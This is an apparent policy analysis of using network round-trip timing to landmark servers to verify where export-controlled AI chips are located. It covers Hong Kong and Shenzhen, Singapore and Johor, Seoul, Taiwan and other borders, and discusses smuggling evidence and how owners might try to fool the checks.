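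In March 2026 the government awarded the land to a subsidiary of Range Intelligent Computing Technology Group, a mainland data-centre company. Range expects to open the site within 42 months and to provide 36 times Hong Kong's current computing power by 2032, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Government announces tender result for Sandy Ridge site*. If computing power elsewhere in Hong Kong did not grow, about 97% of the territory's total would then be within a kilometre of Shenzhen.

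Other projects may also be built near the river. *Planning Statement* (2024) proposes three data centres, with offices and housing, on land bordering Shenzhen.

### A southern site, Tseung Kwan O

For a chip at Tseung Kwan O, placing the landmark behind the chip, on the side away from Shenzhen, would move it towards Dangan, an island about 25 km to the south governed by the mainland city of Zhuhai. Nowhere in Hong Kong is more than about 30 km from mainland-governed land, so a server cannot be placed deep inside the territory.

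Counting Dangan as prohibited ground reduces the RTT limit at Tseung Kwan O from 0.29 to 0.25 ms at fibre speed. The next table applies the placement rule to an outside landmark that is also 25 km from prohibited ground, with a route stretch of 1.5.

| Response overhead | Landmark must be within (fibre speed) | Landmark must be within (vacuum speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10 km | 4 km |
| 0.2 ms | 3 km | No distance works |
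| 0.3 ms | No distance works | No distance works |

An outside landmark can therefore be enough if the chip replies quickly. Assuming signals travel at fibre speed, a server in Kwun Tong, a business district about 6 km away, would work with an overhead of 0.1 ms. With 0.2 ms, the server would have to be in Tseung Kwan O itself. Above 0.25 ms, even a landmark in the same rack would fail.

Cable detours also matter here because, at 0.1 ms of overhead, the fibre between the chip and a landmark 25 km from prohibited territory must be less than 15 km long, whatever its route.

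A planner might ignore Dangan because nobody is likely to run a large data centre there. That would restore the 0.29 ms limit, but the result would then depend on a judgement about the island, much as the earlier Osaka example depended on a judgement about North Korea.

### A northern site, Sandy Ridge

At Sandy Ridge, a chip would have to reply to a landmark in the same rack within 5 microseconds, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or within about 3 at vacuum speed. Even an idle machine can take about 3 microseconds to start sending a packet, and the chip also has to sign its reply.

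Moving the landmark south does not relax the limit, because each extra kilometre between the server and the river adds at least a kilometre of cable, and any detour uses up some of the 5 microseconds.

Using several landmarks does not help either. Let *t* again be the response overhead in milliseconds. At fibre speed, every landmark's bound exceeds its true distance from the chip by at least 100*t* km. Every disc, and the area where the discs overlap, therefore contains a circle of radius 100*t* km centred on the chip. If that circle reaches the border, no arrangement of landmarks can certify the site.

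With an overhead of 0.1 ms, the circle has a radius of 10 km, which rules out certification at Sandy Ridge and everywhere else within 10 km of the mainland. To certify Sandy Ridge, engineers would have to make the whole exchange about 20 times faster. If the US ever permitted chips there, it would have to rely on inspections.

Even if Hong Kong became a permitted destination, chips that Range bought for Sandy Ridge could still need a licence because Range is headquartered in China.

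### Why slow traffic between the cities is no protection

Traffic between Shenzhen and Hong Kong often takes much longer than the distance requires. Areapac, which sells private lines, advertises a delay of 2.4 ms between Hong Kong and Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. It describes this as the one-way time, which makes the RTT about 4.8 ms, but Areapac's *Líneas Dedicadas* gives 2.4 ms as the RTT. At fibre speed, an RTT of 4.8 ms limits the distance to 480 km, and an RTT of 2.4 ms limits it to 240 km. Connecting Luohu to Kowloon, in the south of Hong Kong, would take only 40 km of fibre, which would add 0.4 ms to the RTT. The mainland end of Areapac's line may be elsewhere in Guangdong, which could explain part of the difference.

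Public routes tend to be slower still. Jtti, a hosting company, says packets from the mainland to Hong Kong normally leave through the carrier's ordinary international exit, which carries a huge amount of other traffic. It considers a delay that stays below 45 ms in the evening peak a good result on a premium route. That figure covers the mainland in general, so a planner would have to measure Shenzhen separately. If the carrier's exit were in Guangzhou, a packet from Shenzhen would first travel about 100 km away from Hong Kong.

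Areapac attributes the speed of private lines to a shorter cable route, less equipment along the way, and no queueing behind other people's traffic. A smuggler could get all three advantages by renting a line, which Areapac offers by the month. The timing replies would need hardly any capacity.

Suppose a regulator accepted any reply from Sandy Ridge within 0.5 ms because replies from Shenzhen usually take several milliseconds. Someone could put the chip in Luohu, on the Shenzhen side of the river, and run 5 km of fibre to the landmark. The round trip through the cable would take 0.05 ms, leaving 0.45 ms for the equipment, so the chip could pass the check.

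### Showing that a chip is in neither city

Under current US rules, the practical task is to show that a chip registered elsewhere in Asia has not ended up in Hong Kong or Shenzhen. Smugglers do route chips through other Asian countries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from the research group C4ADS, identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the rest of China between 2023 and 2025.

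This test is far easier because the nearest permitted territory with data centres is Taiwan, roughly 600 km away. Taiwan also holds Pratas, a small island about 300 km from Hong Kong. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to respond to landmarks in four cities to exclude both Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The distances run to the nearest edge of either city, so they are slightly shorter than those between city centres.

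| Landmark | Distance to Hong Kong or Shenzhen | RTT limit at fibre speed | RTT limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaohsiung, southern Taiwan | 590 km | 5.9 ms | 3.9 ms |
| Taipei | 750 km | 7.5 ms | 5.0 ms |
| Manila | 1,100 km | 11.0 ms | 7.3 ms |
| Singapore | 2,550 km | 25.5 ms | 17.0 ms |

If a chip in Taipei answered a local landmark in 2 ms, it would have to be within 200 km of that landmark at fibre speed, a limit that ends 550 km short of Shenzhen. If somebody moved the chip to Hong Kong, its replies to the Taipei landmark would take much longer. The lowest of 50 readings in Hatsnet's *Hong Kong → Taipei, Taiwan RTT* (2026) was 14.2 ms, and even a round trip over perfectly straight fibre would take 7.94 ms.

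One server in Singapore could do the same for much of Southeast Asia. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km away, so with a stretch of 1.5 and an overhead of 1 ms, a chip there would reply in about 5.7 ms, well within both of Singapore's limits. The lowest reading from Hong Kong in Hatsnet's *Hong Kong → Singapore RTT* (2026) was 29.6 ms, which is too slow to pass. Even a perfectly straight fibre would not close the gap, because light would need 25.24 ms for the round trip between the two city centres, more than four times the reply time from Kuala Lumpur.

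The response overhead hardly matters at these distances. An extra millisecond would rule out every site in Hong Kong if the test had to exclude Shenzhen, but in Singapore it uses only 4% of the limit at fibre speed. The landmarks in Taipei, Manila and Singapore would already be part of a network of several dozen, so excluding Hong Kong and Shenzhen requires no extra servers. Excluding those two cities does not exclude the rest of China, and for a chip in Taiwan, the mainland coast across the strait sets the stricter limit.

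The same conclusions apply to Macau and Zhuhai. Everywhere in Macau is within about 5 km of Zhuhai, so a landmark beside a chip in Macau would need a reply in under 0.05 ms at fibre speed, or 0.03 ms at vacuum speed, to rule out Zhuhai. Macau and Zhuhai are both prohibited, so there is no need to tell them apart. The landmarks in Taiwan, Manila and Singapore can exclude Macau and the city of Zhuhai with almost the same limits as for Hong Kong.

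### The H200 stockpile

Many of the chips in Hong Kong are not running. In early November 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there, awaiting shipment to the mainland (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, 2026). The US allows Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

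China's government has more reason than the US to care whether these chips are in Hong Kong or on the mainland. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese regulators told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Beijing wants to keep the hardware off the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* points out that engineers on the mainland can still use chips in Hong Kong over cross-border links. A US regulator concerned about who benefits from the computing power would therefore learn little from the chips' location.

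Hong Kong lacks the data-centre capacity to run the whole stockpile of 600,000 chips. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kW, so the stockpile would need around 750 MW. CBRE's *Valuer Insights* puts the territory's existing capacity at just over 600 MW. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported in August that most licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

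A landmark cannot time a chip that is switched off in a box, so the result is "cannot tell", whether the box is in Hong Kong, in Shenzhen or on a lorry between them. If chips in a working data centre suddenly stopped responding, that might prompt a call or a visit, but chips in a warehouse are normally switched off, so a theft would change nothing that the landmark could measure.

An installed H200 may not support a location check. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to offer its location feature first on its newer Blackwell chips and was still examining options for the H200's generation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

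Checking that the stockpile is intact requires counting it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing carriers' tracking data, warehouse receipts and inventory logs with the export licence, though they rate document checks as only weakly effective because people can forge the papers. Inspectors could also look for a random sample of serial numbers. If 1% of the 600,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. To rule out replicas, inspectors could run a few of the sampled chips in a test server and have each sign a challenge.

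There is a strong financial incentive to remove chips. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier.

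## Singapore and Malaysia

The strait between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor is about as easy to cross as the Shenzhen River, but China is well over 1,000 km away. A regulator might want to know whether a chip sold to a data centre in Johor has gone to China, crossed into Singapore, or left its registered address. Timing can easily rule out China, but it often cannot show which side of the strait the chip is on. It can check an address only by comparing new readings with old ones.

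### Ruling out China

Apart from disputed islands, the Chinese land nearest to Singapore is the south coast of Hainan, an island province about 1,970 km away. China also occupies several reefs in the disputed Spratly Islands, and the closest, Cuarteron Reef, is about 1,310 km from Singapore. A reef is an unlikely site for a large data centre, but the limits exclude Cuarteron anyway.

| Landmark | Distance to Cuarteron Reef | RTT limit to exclude the reef (fibre / vacuum speed) | Distance to Hainan | RTT limit to exclude Hainan (fibre / vacuum speed) |
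|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore or southern Johor | 1,310 km | 13.1 / 8.7 ms | 1,970 km | 19.7 / 13.1 ms |
| Cyberjaya, near Kuala Lumpur | 1,400 km | 14.0 / 9.3 ms | 1,890 km | 18.9 / 12.6 ms |

A chip in the same city as the landmark should reply in well under 1 ms if its equipment is fast. Even a response overhead of 1 ms would use less than 8% of Singapore's 13.1 ms limit.

A server in Singapore can also rule out China for chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away. Console Connect's *Singapore Data Centers & Latency* lists an RTT of 8.64 ms between the two cities, measured in September 2019. At fibre speed, this gives a bound of 864 km, far short of the reef. At vacuum speed, the bound is 1,296 km, only 14 km short of the reef, and an extra 0.1 ms for the chip to sign its reply would use up that margin.

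Myanmar, which is also under a US arms embargo, is closer than China. Its southern tip is about 1,120 km from Singapore, so the same reading from Kuala Lumpur would exclude Myanmar at fibre speed but not at vacuum speed.

### Telling Johor from Singapore

This border has recently become more important to the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore, or to transfer them within either country, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. A chip licensed for only one of the two countries is not allowed in the other. Malaysia's own permit rule also covers chips that leave for Singapore.

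The strait is about 1 km wide at the Causeway, the older of two road crossings, and about 2 km wide at the Second Link bridge to the west. Singapore's main island is about 50 km by 27 km, and no part of it is more than about 25 km from Malaysia.

The table gives approximate straight-line distances from some of the main data-centre districts to the other side of the strait. For three response overheads, it also shows how close a landmark must be to a chip in each district to certify it. The calculation assumes fibre speed, a route stretch of 1.5 and a landmark as far from the border as the chip. "None" means that even a landmark in the same rack could not certify the chip.

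| District | Border gap | Overhead 0.05 ms | Overhead 0.1 ms | Overhead 0.2 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer Rajah, Singapore | 18 km | 8.7 km | 5.3 km | None |
| International Business Park, Singapore | 14 km | 6 km | 2.7 km | None |
| Tai Seng, Singapore | 11 km | 4 km | 0.7 km | None |
| Loyang, Singapore | 7 km | 1.3 km | None | None |
| Tuas, Singapore | 4 km | None | None | None |
| Nusajaya Tech Park, Johor | 8 km | 2 km | None | None |
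| Sedenak, Johor | 35 km | 20 km | 17 km | 10 km |

With an overhead of 0.1 ms, one server could cover most of the Ayer Rajah district. Baxtel, a data-centre directory, lists Equinix's SG1 building as 0.08 miles (about 130 m) from its SG3 building, and STT Singapore 4 as about 530 m from SG3. A landmark in SG3 could certify chips in both of the other buildings. A chip at STT Jurong, about 6 km away, would get a bound of 19 km, which just reaches Malaysia. At Tai Seng, the landmark would have to be in the same building as the chip or very near it.

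Placing the server farther south would move it away from Johor but closer to Indonesian islands about 20 km from Ayer Rajah. Indonesia has also needed US licences since November, so the location check would have to show that a chip licensed only for Singapore is not in Indonesia either.

At the speed of light in a vacuum, an overhead of 0.1 ms adds 15 km to the bound, which rules out every district in the table except Ayer Rajah and Sedenak. The landmark at Ayer Rajah would have to be within 1.3 km of the chip.

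Equinix (2024) puts its JH1 data centre in Nusajaya 15 km from Singapore, and Baxtel's *Nxera* gives the same distance to Tuas Checkpoint, at the Singapore end of the Second Link. This is probably the driving distance, since the nearest part of Singapore is about 8 km away in a straight line. The difference matters because, with an overhead of 0.1 ms, a 15 km gap to the border would allow a landmark up to 3.3 km from the chip, but with an 8 km gap no landmark would be close enough.

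A building with good network connections can still be a poor place for this test. DC Tuas, at the western end of Singapore, is open to many carriers and has its own submarine-cable landing station, according to JTC, Singapore's industrial-land agency. A landmark there would be well placed to rule out China, but to rule out Johor it would need a reply within 0.04 ms.

The only published delay across the strait is too long to tell Singapore from Johor. Zenlayer, which rents out servers in Nusajaya, advertises 2 ms to Singapore's carriers. At fibre speed, a delay of 2 ms shows only that a chip is within 200 km of the server if the figure is a round trip, or within 400 km if it is one way. Either radius covers all of Singapore and Johor.

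Faster links are possible, since Nusajaya and Ayer Rajah are only about 25 km apart and light in a straight fibre would make the round trip in 0.25 ms. A regulator who accepted any reply to a Singapore landmark within 1 ms as evidence that the chip was in Singapore could therefore be wrong. A data centre in Singapore can even be closer to a site in Johor than to another site in Singapore. Nxera's DC West in Singapore is 13.2 km from a planned data centre in Johor and 14.7 km from 1-Net North, which is also in Singapore, according to Baxtel's *Nxera and Telekom Malaysia Top Out Johor, Malaysia Data Center*.

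Routes within Johor may also be longer than the table assumes. Speakers at a June 2026 forum said the state needed more varied links between data centres and more long-distance fibre, according to w.media's *Johor’s ‘connectivity deficit’ will hamper growth* (2026). If two neighbouring buildings in Nusajaya exchanged traffic only in Singapore, the detour would add about 50 km to the bound.

Sedenak is much easier to tell apart from Singapore because it is farther from the border and a landmark can go on its inland side. With an overhead of 0.1 ms, that landmark could be up to 50 km farther inland than the chip. An inland landmark would not help at Nusajaya with the same overhead, because the equipment delay alone takes up the whole margin provided by the distance to the border.

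### Kuala Lumpur

Kuala Lumpur has none of these difficulties. Intelligent CIO APAC reports that Equinix's KL1 data centre is in Cyberjaya, a technology district south of the city. Cyberjaya is about 280 km from the nearest part of Singapore, and a chip in central Kuala Lumpur would be about 25 km from a landmark there. Even with an overhead of 1 ms, the chip's maximum distance from the landmark would be calculated as 138 km at fibre speed or 206 km at vacuum speed, so it could not be in Singapore.

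The Indonesian island of Rupat, about 90 km from Cyberjaya, is closer than Singapore. To show that a chip had not left Malaysia at all, the test would also have to exclude Rupat. The chip's overhead could then be at most about 0.5 ms at fibre speed or 0.2 ms at vacuum speed.

A landmark in Singapore cannot replace the one in Cyberjaya for this purpose, because every disc around it includes part of Singapore.

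### Checking the registered address

IAPS suggests recording how long a chip normally takes to respond to a landmark server, then investigating if that time suddenly changes. It credits the idea to the researcher Lennart Heim. Such a change could reveal that the chip has moved, even where the distance bound is too large to identify the building.

Suppose a chip is registered in Nusajaya, Malaysia, with one landmark 2 km away and another in Ayer Rajah, Singapore. The overhead is 0.1 ms, and the network adds 2 ms to a round trip across the strait. If the owner moved the chip to a building 1 km from the Ayer Rajah landmark, the round-trip times to the two landmarks would roughly swap.

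| Situation | RTT to Nusajaya landmark | RTT to Ayer Rajah landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at its registered address | 0.13 ms | 2.10 ms |
| Chip moved to Ayer Rajah | 2.10 ms | 0.12 ms |
| Chip moved, with 1.98 ms of delay added to its replies to Ayer Rajah | 2.10 ms | 2.10 ms |
| Chip not moved, but its local traffic now goes through Singapore | 4.10 ms | 2.10 ms |

The fall to 0.12 ms proves that the chip moved, because a reply that fast must come from within 12 km of Ayer Rajah, and Malaysia is 18 km away. A new cable from Nusajaya could not produce such a fast reply.

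An owner hiding the move could delay replies to Ayer Rajah until that reading looked normal. The only remaining sign would be the slower reply to the Nusajaya landmark, which can also happen when the chip has not moved. IAPS warns that changes in a data centre's connections or the wider Internet can shift the baseline too.

The operator can tell many of these cases apart by timing other equipment in the building. A new route should slow every machine that uses the same connection. If a sealed reference device there still responds in 0.13 ms but the chips take 2.10 ms, somebody has probably moved the chips or changed their connection, and an inspector should find out which.

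An owner could also falsify the baseline by delaying a chip's replies during registration, then removing the delay after moving the chip so that replies took the same total time over the longer distance. An inspector should therefore check how the chip is connected when the operator takes the first readings.

The checks would probably miss very short moves. Moving a chip to a warehouse 2 km farther from the landmark would add only about 0.03 ms on an ordinary route. A move to Sedenak, about 33 km from Nusajaya, would add at least 0.3 ms and be much easier to detect. A chip on its way to China would first stop replying, and this could be the only warning while it was still in Malaysia.

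### Where the diverted chips went

Trade records suggest that many servers have gone from Malaysia to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling on that scale but does not prove it. For example, if a Malaysian factory sold ordinary servers through a dealer in Singapore, Malaysia might record an export to Singapore while China recorded an import from Malaysia.

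Prices are better evidence of what the shipments contained. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculated that servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade with China were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They argue that only AI servers cost that much. The average rose sharply in 2026, after Malaysia introduced its export permits, so the permits do not appear to have stopped the trade.

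Individual cases also point to this route. In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte checked the serial numbers of AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai and said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (The Star, 2026).

Malaysian customs has intercepted some shipments leaving the country. In June it seized 72 server units declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October it intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both were bound for unnamed destinations in Asia. Goods that only pass through an airport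 are never connected to a network there, so a landmark server in Malaysia could not have timed their responses.

The largest open case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data-centre space in Malaysia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If the other 50,000 went to China, they would provide as much computing power as about 111,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for all smuggling to China through 2025. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

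Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country, and denied having cleared Megaspeed (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

None of this evidence concerns chips meant for Johor that ended up in use in Singapore. Ruling out China matters most for enforcement, and it is also what timing does best. A site test is the next most important because it can give warning before chips leave Malaysia. Telling Johor from Singapore matters for licences and permits, but there is much less evidence of harm from chips crossing the strait and staying there.

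To find missing chips, however, the regulator needs a list of the chips that should be replying. Import permits cannot supply it, because Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. The list could come from manufacturers' serial numbers, as the Gigabyte case shows, or from the new US licences. If every imported chip needed a certificate within a few weeks of delivery and regular renewals after that, the regulator could detect 50,000 missing chips by their missing certificates. Some of these chips might be in storage or awaiting repair, but inspectors would know which serial numbers to look for.

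A certificate would still not show who was using a chip. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and Malaysian data centres do not have to disclose their end users.

### A minimum set of landmarks

A sensible minimum for the area would be three landmarks, one each in Ayer Rajah, Nusajaya and Cyberjaya. The trial count for the worldwide network already includes one server each for Singapore, Johor Bahru and Kuala Lumpur, so these three would not increase it.

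The table shows the sums with an overhead of 0.1 ms, a stretch of 1.5 for local routes, Zenlayer's 2 ms for the route across the strait and Console Connect's 8.64 ms between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur. The last column shows whether the reading proves that a chip in Singapore is not in Malaysia, or that a chip in Malaysia is not in Singapore.

| Chip's location | Landmark | RTT | Bound (fibre / vacuum speed) | Rules out China? | Rules out the other country? |
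|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer Rajah, 1 km from landmark | Ayer Rajah | 0.12 ms | 12 / 17 km | Yes | Yes |
| Nusajaya, 2 km from landmark | Nusajaya | 0.13 ms | 13 / 20 km | Yes | No |
| Nusajaya | Ayer Rajah | 2.10 ms | 210 / 315 km | Yes | No |
| Central Kuala Lumpur | Cyberjaya | 0.48 ms | 48 / 71 km | Yes | Yes |
| Central Kuala Lumpur | Ayer Rajah | 8.74 ms | 874 / 1,311 km | At fibre speed only | No |
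| Ayer Rajah | Cyberjaya | 8.74 ms | 874 / 1,311 km | Yes | No |

The Ayer Rajah server alone could rule out China at fibre speed for all three places. The Cyberjaya server is a backup and lets chips in Kuala Lumpur pass at vacuum speed too. A server in Nusajaya would mainly provide baselines for the data centres around it. Baxtel places STT's Johor campus, Equinix JH1 and a Microsoft plot all about 2 km from Nxera's Johor site, so one server could take readings for several owners.

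If Malaysia or the US used timing to enforce the border between Johor and Singapore, a fourth landmark at Sedenak could certify chips up to 10 km away even with an overhead of 0.2 ms. Chips at Nusajaya would still need audits unless engineers reduced the overhead there to below 0.08 ms.

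## Other borders within a few hundred kilometres

Few data-centre cities are as close to a sensitive border as northern Hong Kong or Johor. Most of those near prohibited territory are 35 to 350 km from it, which is far enough for timing to distinguish the two sides if the landmark is in the right place.

The table covers cities where companies run or plan large data centres. Border gaps are approximate straight-line distances to the nearest land that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls, including islands. Each RTT limit assumes that the landmark is as far from that land as the chip is. The table leaves out other neighbours, such as Azerbaijan, although moving a chip there that is licensed only for Armenia would also break US rules.

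| Site and prohibited ground | Border gap | RTT limit (fibre / vacuum speed) | Likely landmark host | What is known about the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, North Korea | 38 km | 0.38 / 0.25 ms | Carrier buildings in and south of Seoul | The North's links run through China and Russia |
| Seoul, China | 350 km | 3.5 / 2.3 ms | The same | Direct on leased lines, often roundabout on the public Internet |
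| Hsinchu, Fujian | 135 km | 1.35 / 0.9 ms | Taipei or Hsinchu | Fairly direct from Taipei to Hong Kong; not known within Taiwan |
| Taichung, Fujian | 160 km | 1.6 / 1.1 ms | Taichung | As for Hsinchu |
| Hanoi, Guangxi | 135 km | 1.35 / 0.9 ms | The VNIX exchange in Hanoi | Not known |
| Gdańsk, Kaliningrad | 65 km | 0.65 / 0.43 ms | Artnet, linked to the POM-IX exchange | Kaliningrad's main Russian link is a long submarine cable |
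| Helsinki, Russian islets | 100 km | 1.0 / 0.67 ms | An exchange in Helsinki | Baltic traffic changes route when cables break |
| Hamina (Finland), Russia | 35 km | 0.35 / 0.23 ms | Hamina or Kotka | Not known |
| Abu Dhabi, Iran's island of Sirri | 160 km | 1.6 / 1.1 ms | A carrier-neutral data centre in Abu Dhabi | Iran's connections depend on its government |
| Dubai, Abu Musa (held by Iran) | 75 km | 0.75 / 0.5 ms | The UAE-IX exchange in Dubai | As for Abu Dhabi |
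| Hrazdan (Armenia), Iran | 80 km | 0.8 / 0.53 ms | Hrazdan itself | International traffic relies heavily on Georgia |
| Ekibastuz (Kazakhstan), Russia | 200 km | 2.0 / 1.3 ms | Ekibastuz itself | Much regional traffic crosses Russia |

Armenia and Kazakhstan have recently begun hosting advanced AI chips. The cloud company Firebird obtained a US export licence for Armenia in November 2025 and opened a site at Hrazdan in August 2026 with 6,144 Nvidia B200 chips, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory*. Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 chips there by the end of 2027. In Kazakhstan, ForkLog reports that a national supercomputer already runs on H200s. BIS has also authorised exports for a 125 MW campus at Ekibastuz, according to Korzhumbayev's *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure*. The Armenian chips may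 be easier to check because the B200 is part of the Blackwell generation, in which Nvidia planned to introduce its location feature.

### Seoul, North Korea and China

Central Seoul is about 38 km from North Korea. If the chip's response overhead is 0.2 ms, a landmark equally far from the border has to be within 12 km of the chip to rule out North Korea at fibre speed, or within 3.5 km at vacuum speed. Moving the landmark south helps a little. Anyang, about 20 km south of central Seoul, is about 51 km from North Korea. A landmark there would give a chip in central Seoul a fibre-speed bound of about 50 km, which is just short enough to rule out North Korea.

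Finding hosts should not be difficult. IPinfo already has 15 measuring servers in four South Korean cities, including Seoul and Chuncheon. The Internet company Naver has a large data centre in Chuncheon, about 45 km from the border.

A less strict test is possible because North Korea is so isolated. 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) describes a nationwide fibre network that carries only domestic traffic. Some universities and organisations in Pyongyang have heavily monitored Internet access. IPinfo's *North Korea* lists a single registered network with 1,024 addresses, the same number that Aben's *The Internet in North Korea* reported in 2015. The network's only visible connection to the rest of the Internet was then through China Unicom. By June 2025 it also had one through Russia, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Hit by Major Internet Outage, Likely Due to Internal Cause*.

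Distance can rule out North Korea without a vague argument about its poor connections. A reply that leaves North Korea through China must travel at least about 350 km to reach Seoul, because no part of China is closer than that. The route through Russia is longer still. At fibre speed, a reply that reaches a Seoul landmark less than 3.5 ms after the landmark sends its request therefore cannot have come from North Korea by either route. Relaying it through a satellite 550 km up would not help, since the round trip would take at least 7.3 ms even at vacuum speed.

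The remaining possibility is a direct cable or a short radio link across the inter-Korean border. Cables have crossed it before, for official hotlines and for the Kaesong industrial park, which closed in 2016. A 1 ms reply therefore rules out China but does not strictly rule out North Korea, so the operator should record the two results separately. A strange source address would be weaker evidence than the timing. Aben notes that researchers had found addresses registered to North Korea's state telecom company inside blocks assigned to China.

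China is farther from Seoul but much better connected. Its nearest territory is in Liaoning province, beyond North Korea. The tip of Shandong, across the Yellow Sea, is slightly farther, at about 380 km. One landmark in Seoul can rule out both locations for chips anywhere in the metropolitan area. Even with a millisecond of overhead, a chip 50 km from the landmark would have a fibre-speed bound of only 175 km.

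The same landmark could not do this for Busan, 325 km to the south-east, because the bound there would be nearly 500 km before any overhead. Busan needs its own server. That server could also cover Ulsan, where SK Group and Amazon announced a large AI data centre in 2025.

### Why borrowed calibration fails in Seoul

Seoul also shows why a planner shouldn't convert delay into distance using a rate from another route. In the IAPS averages mentioned earlier, the delay between Seoul and Shanghai is about 356 ms and the delay between Seoul and Bratislava is about 349 ms, although Shanghai is roughly 870 km from Seoul and Bratislava roughly 8,200 km. A planner who used the rate from the Bratislava route would estimate that a chip in Shanghai was about 8,400 km from Seoul.

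Distance and submarine cables alone do not explain the slow Seoul–Shanghai connection, where the average round trip took about 41 times the minimum in fibre. Taipei and Hong Kong are 810 km apart, and Hatsnet's *Taipei, Taiwan → Hong Kong RTT* gives 15.5 ms, less than twice the minimum. Gdańsk is about 8,000 km from Shanghai, but even its connection was faster than Seoul's, averaging 267 ms in April 2025 according to WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics Gdansk and Shanghai*. The lowest of the 30 pings in that average was 229 ms, so using the average instead of the lowest would have added about 3,750 km to the fibre-speed bound.

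A slow route mainly causes chips to fail the check even though their reported location is true. It is more dangerous to assume that every reply from Shanghai will be slow. *Shanghai-Seoul IPLC Leased Line*, a sales page, advertises a private line with a latency of 21 ms and lists 60 to 100 ms for the public Internet. The next table shows where a Seoul landmark would place a chip in Shanghai that used the private line, assuming the 21 ms is a round trip.

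| Rate used to convert delay into distance | Distance per ms of RTT | Calculated distance for a 21 ms reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the 356 ms Seoul–Shanghai average | 2.4 km | 51 km |
| Fitted to the advertised 60 ms on the public Internet | 14.5 km | about 305 km |
| Fitted to the Seoul–Bratislava average | 23.5 km | about 490 km |
| Fibre speed | 100 km | 2,100 km |

All three fitted rates underestimate the chip's distance from Seoul. The first two put it closer to Seoul than any part of China is, so a test that relied on them would certify a chip in Shanghai. Fibre speed gives a very large disc, but it contains Shanghai, so the chip correctly fails. A line with those specifications starts at HK$950 a month (about US$120), so smugglers can probably afford one.

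### Taiwan's west coast

The test is much easier in Taiwan than in Seoul because of the Taiwan Strait. Data centres are unlikely to be in open water, so a disc around a Taiwanese landmark can extend well over 100 km out to sea without reaching mainland China.

The three Taiwanese servers in the earlier trial count, in Taipei, Taichung and Kaohsiung, should cover the west coast at fibre speed if domestic routes are reasonably direct. The hardest site is Hsinchu, which has Taiwan's best-known science park and is near the narrowest part of the strait. Taipei is about 64 km from the park and 170 km from Fujian. With a stretch of 1.5 and an overhead of 0.2 ms, the test would place a chip in the park within about 116 km of Taipei at fibre speed, which is close enough to rule out Fujian. At vacuum speed the bound would be about 174 km, which is slightly too large. Adding a server in Hsinchu or cutting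 the overhead to 0.1 ms would solve the problem.

The implementation outline based on IAPS's work says the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas need particularly dense coverage because of the smuggling risk. This seems too cautious for Taiwan. A high smuggling risk is a reason to check chips more often, but how close the server must be depends on the distance to prohibited territory, and every site on Taiwan's main island is more than 120 km across the strait from mainland China.

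Placing a landmark behind the chip is less useful here than it looks on a map. Hualien, on the east coast, is about 235 km from the mainland and only about 95 km from Taichung, but high mountains separate the two cities. If the cable between them runs through Taipei, it is at least 250 km long, so the distance bound reaches Fujian even without any equipment delay. A server in Taichung works much better, even though it is closer to the mainland.

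Good connections across the strait do not weaken the test. A submarine cable has linked Fuzhou with the coast north of Taipei since 2013, but its landing points are about 200 km apart, so light in the cable needs at least 2 ms for the round trip. A landmark in Taipei would accept only replies that arrive within 1.7 ms.

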